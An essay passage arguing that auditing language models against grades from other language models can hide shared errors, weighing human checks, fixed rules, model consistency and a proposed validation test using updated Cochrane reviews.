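If auditors test language models against grades produced by language models, shared errors will look like accuracy. Suppose a grading model rates evidence from small trials one level too high, and 30 of the 100 claims in an audit rest on small trials. A model with the same bias will match the grading model's grades on all 30. Its mean signed error will be zero, although it overclaims by 0.30 levels on average. A model that grades every claim correctly will score −0.30, and the auditor will report that it hedges too much.

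Models could plausibly share errors because they learn from much of the same text. GUIDE shows how such errors can go undetected. Two agents extracted data from each study, and the software alerted an expert when their answers differed. The remaining errors, about 2% of the items, were all missing numbers that raised no alert because the agents' answers did not differ.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated research abstracts. They agreed well with one another but only moderately with human experts. We would expect this pattern if the models shared errors, but also if they were all fairly accurate and the experts were inconsistent, so an auditor can't tell from this result which group to trust.

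Fixed rules reduce the problem, since a published rule does not change to suit the model under test. But they do not correct errors in their inputs. If a language model rates the trials' risk of bias and a rule combines the ratings, the model's errors carry over into the grade. A bad rule, such as judging inconsistency by I² alone, also produces the same error every time it is applied.

Human checks can miss most of a machine's errors when the checker sees its answers first. TRoB-1 made 42 errors when the first clinician used it and 43 when the second did. The clinicians corrected 13 and 18 of these, or 31% and 42%. They never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so the checks were still worthwhile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians also read the model's explanations, which it had written to support its judgements, and that this may have influenced them.

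An audit is safer if experts grade a random sample of claims before they see the machine's grades. The sample should include claims on which all the models agree, because errors the models share are most likely to go unnoticed there. Two experts should grade each claim independently, since a 65% match between expert and machine means little until the auditor knows how often two experts match. A random sample will still miss rare problems, and in some specialties it will include hardly any high-certainty evidence.

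Published reasons let outsiders challenge a grade. TRoB-1 quotes the passage from the trial report on which it bases each judgement, so a reader can quickly check whether the passage supports the judgement. But the reader can't tell from the quotation whether the report contradicts itself elsewhere or whether the search missed a trial. An auditor with 10,000 machine-made grades will also read very few of the reasons.

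### The case for a consistent machine

Supporters of automation can answer that human grades are too inconsistent to be a good standard, while software would apply the same rules to every claim. It could also regrade the whole key when the guidance changes or new trials appear, and grade each claim at several thresholds. An auditor who mainly wants to compare models might accept a slightly crude standard if it is the same for every model.

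Language models do not automatically provide this consistency. When Rose and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the same trials, it gave the same overall rating 75% of the time. The four models in Nyrhi's study had kappas of only 0.34 to 0.52 with their own earlier ratings on RoB 2. TRoB-1, however, reproduced all 322 responses exactly when Li and colleagues repeated its judgements on the same laptop. Yet the two clinicians who used it agreed on only 77% of their final ratings, partly because they had given it different passages. To get consistent grades, an auditor therefore has to keep the model, its settings and the input text the same.

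Consistency can also make errors more harmful. Random errors by human raters seldom favour one model over another, and a larger sample helps to reveal the true order. If a machine always overrates small trials, a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong order. The case for machine grades is therefore strongest where people have soundly rated the individual studies and the remaining steps follow published rules, as in Kamso's project, and weakest where a language model makes every judgement.

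The best way to choose between human and machine grades would be to test which better predict whether effects stay on the same side of their thresholds after new trials are added. Software makes this test much easier, because a rule-based tool could grade the original versions of several thousand Cochrane reviews that have since gained new trials. Researchers could then compare how well the tool's grades and the reviewers' own grades predicted the updated results.
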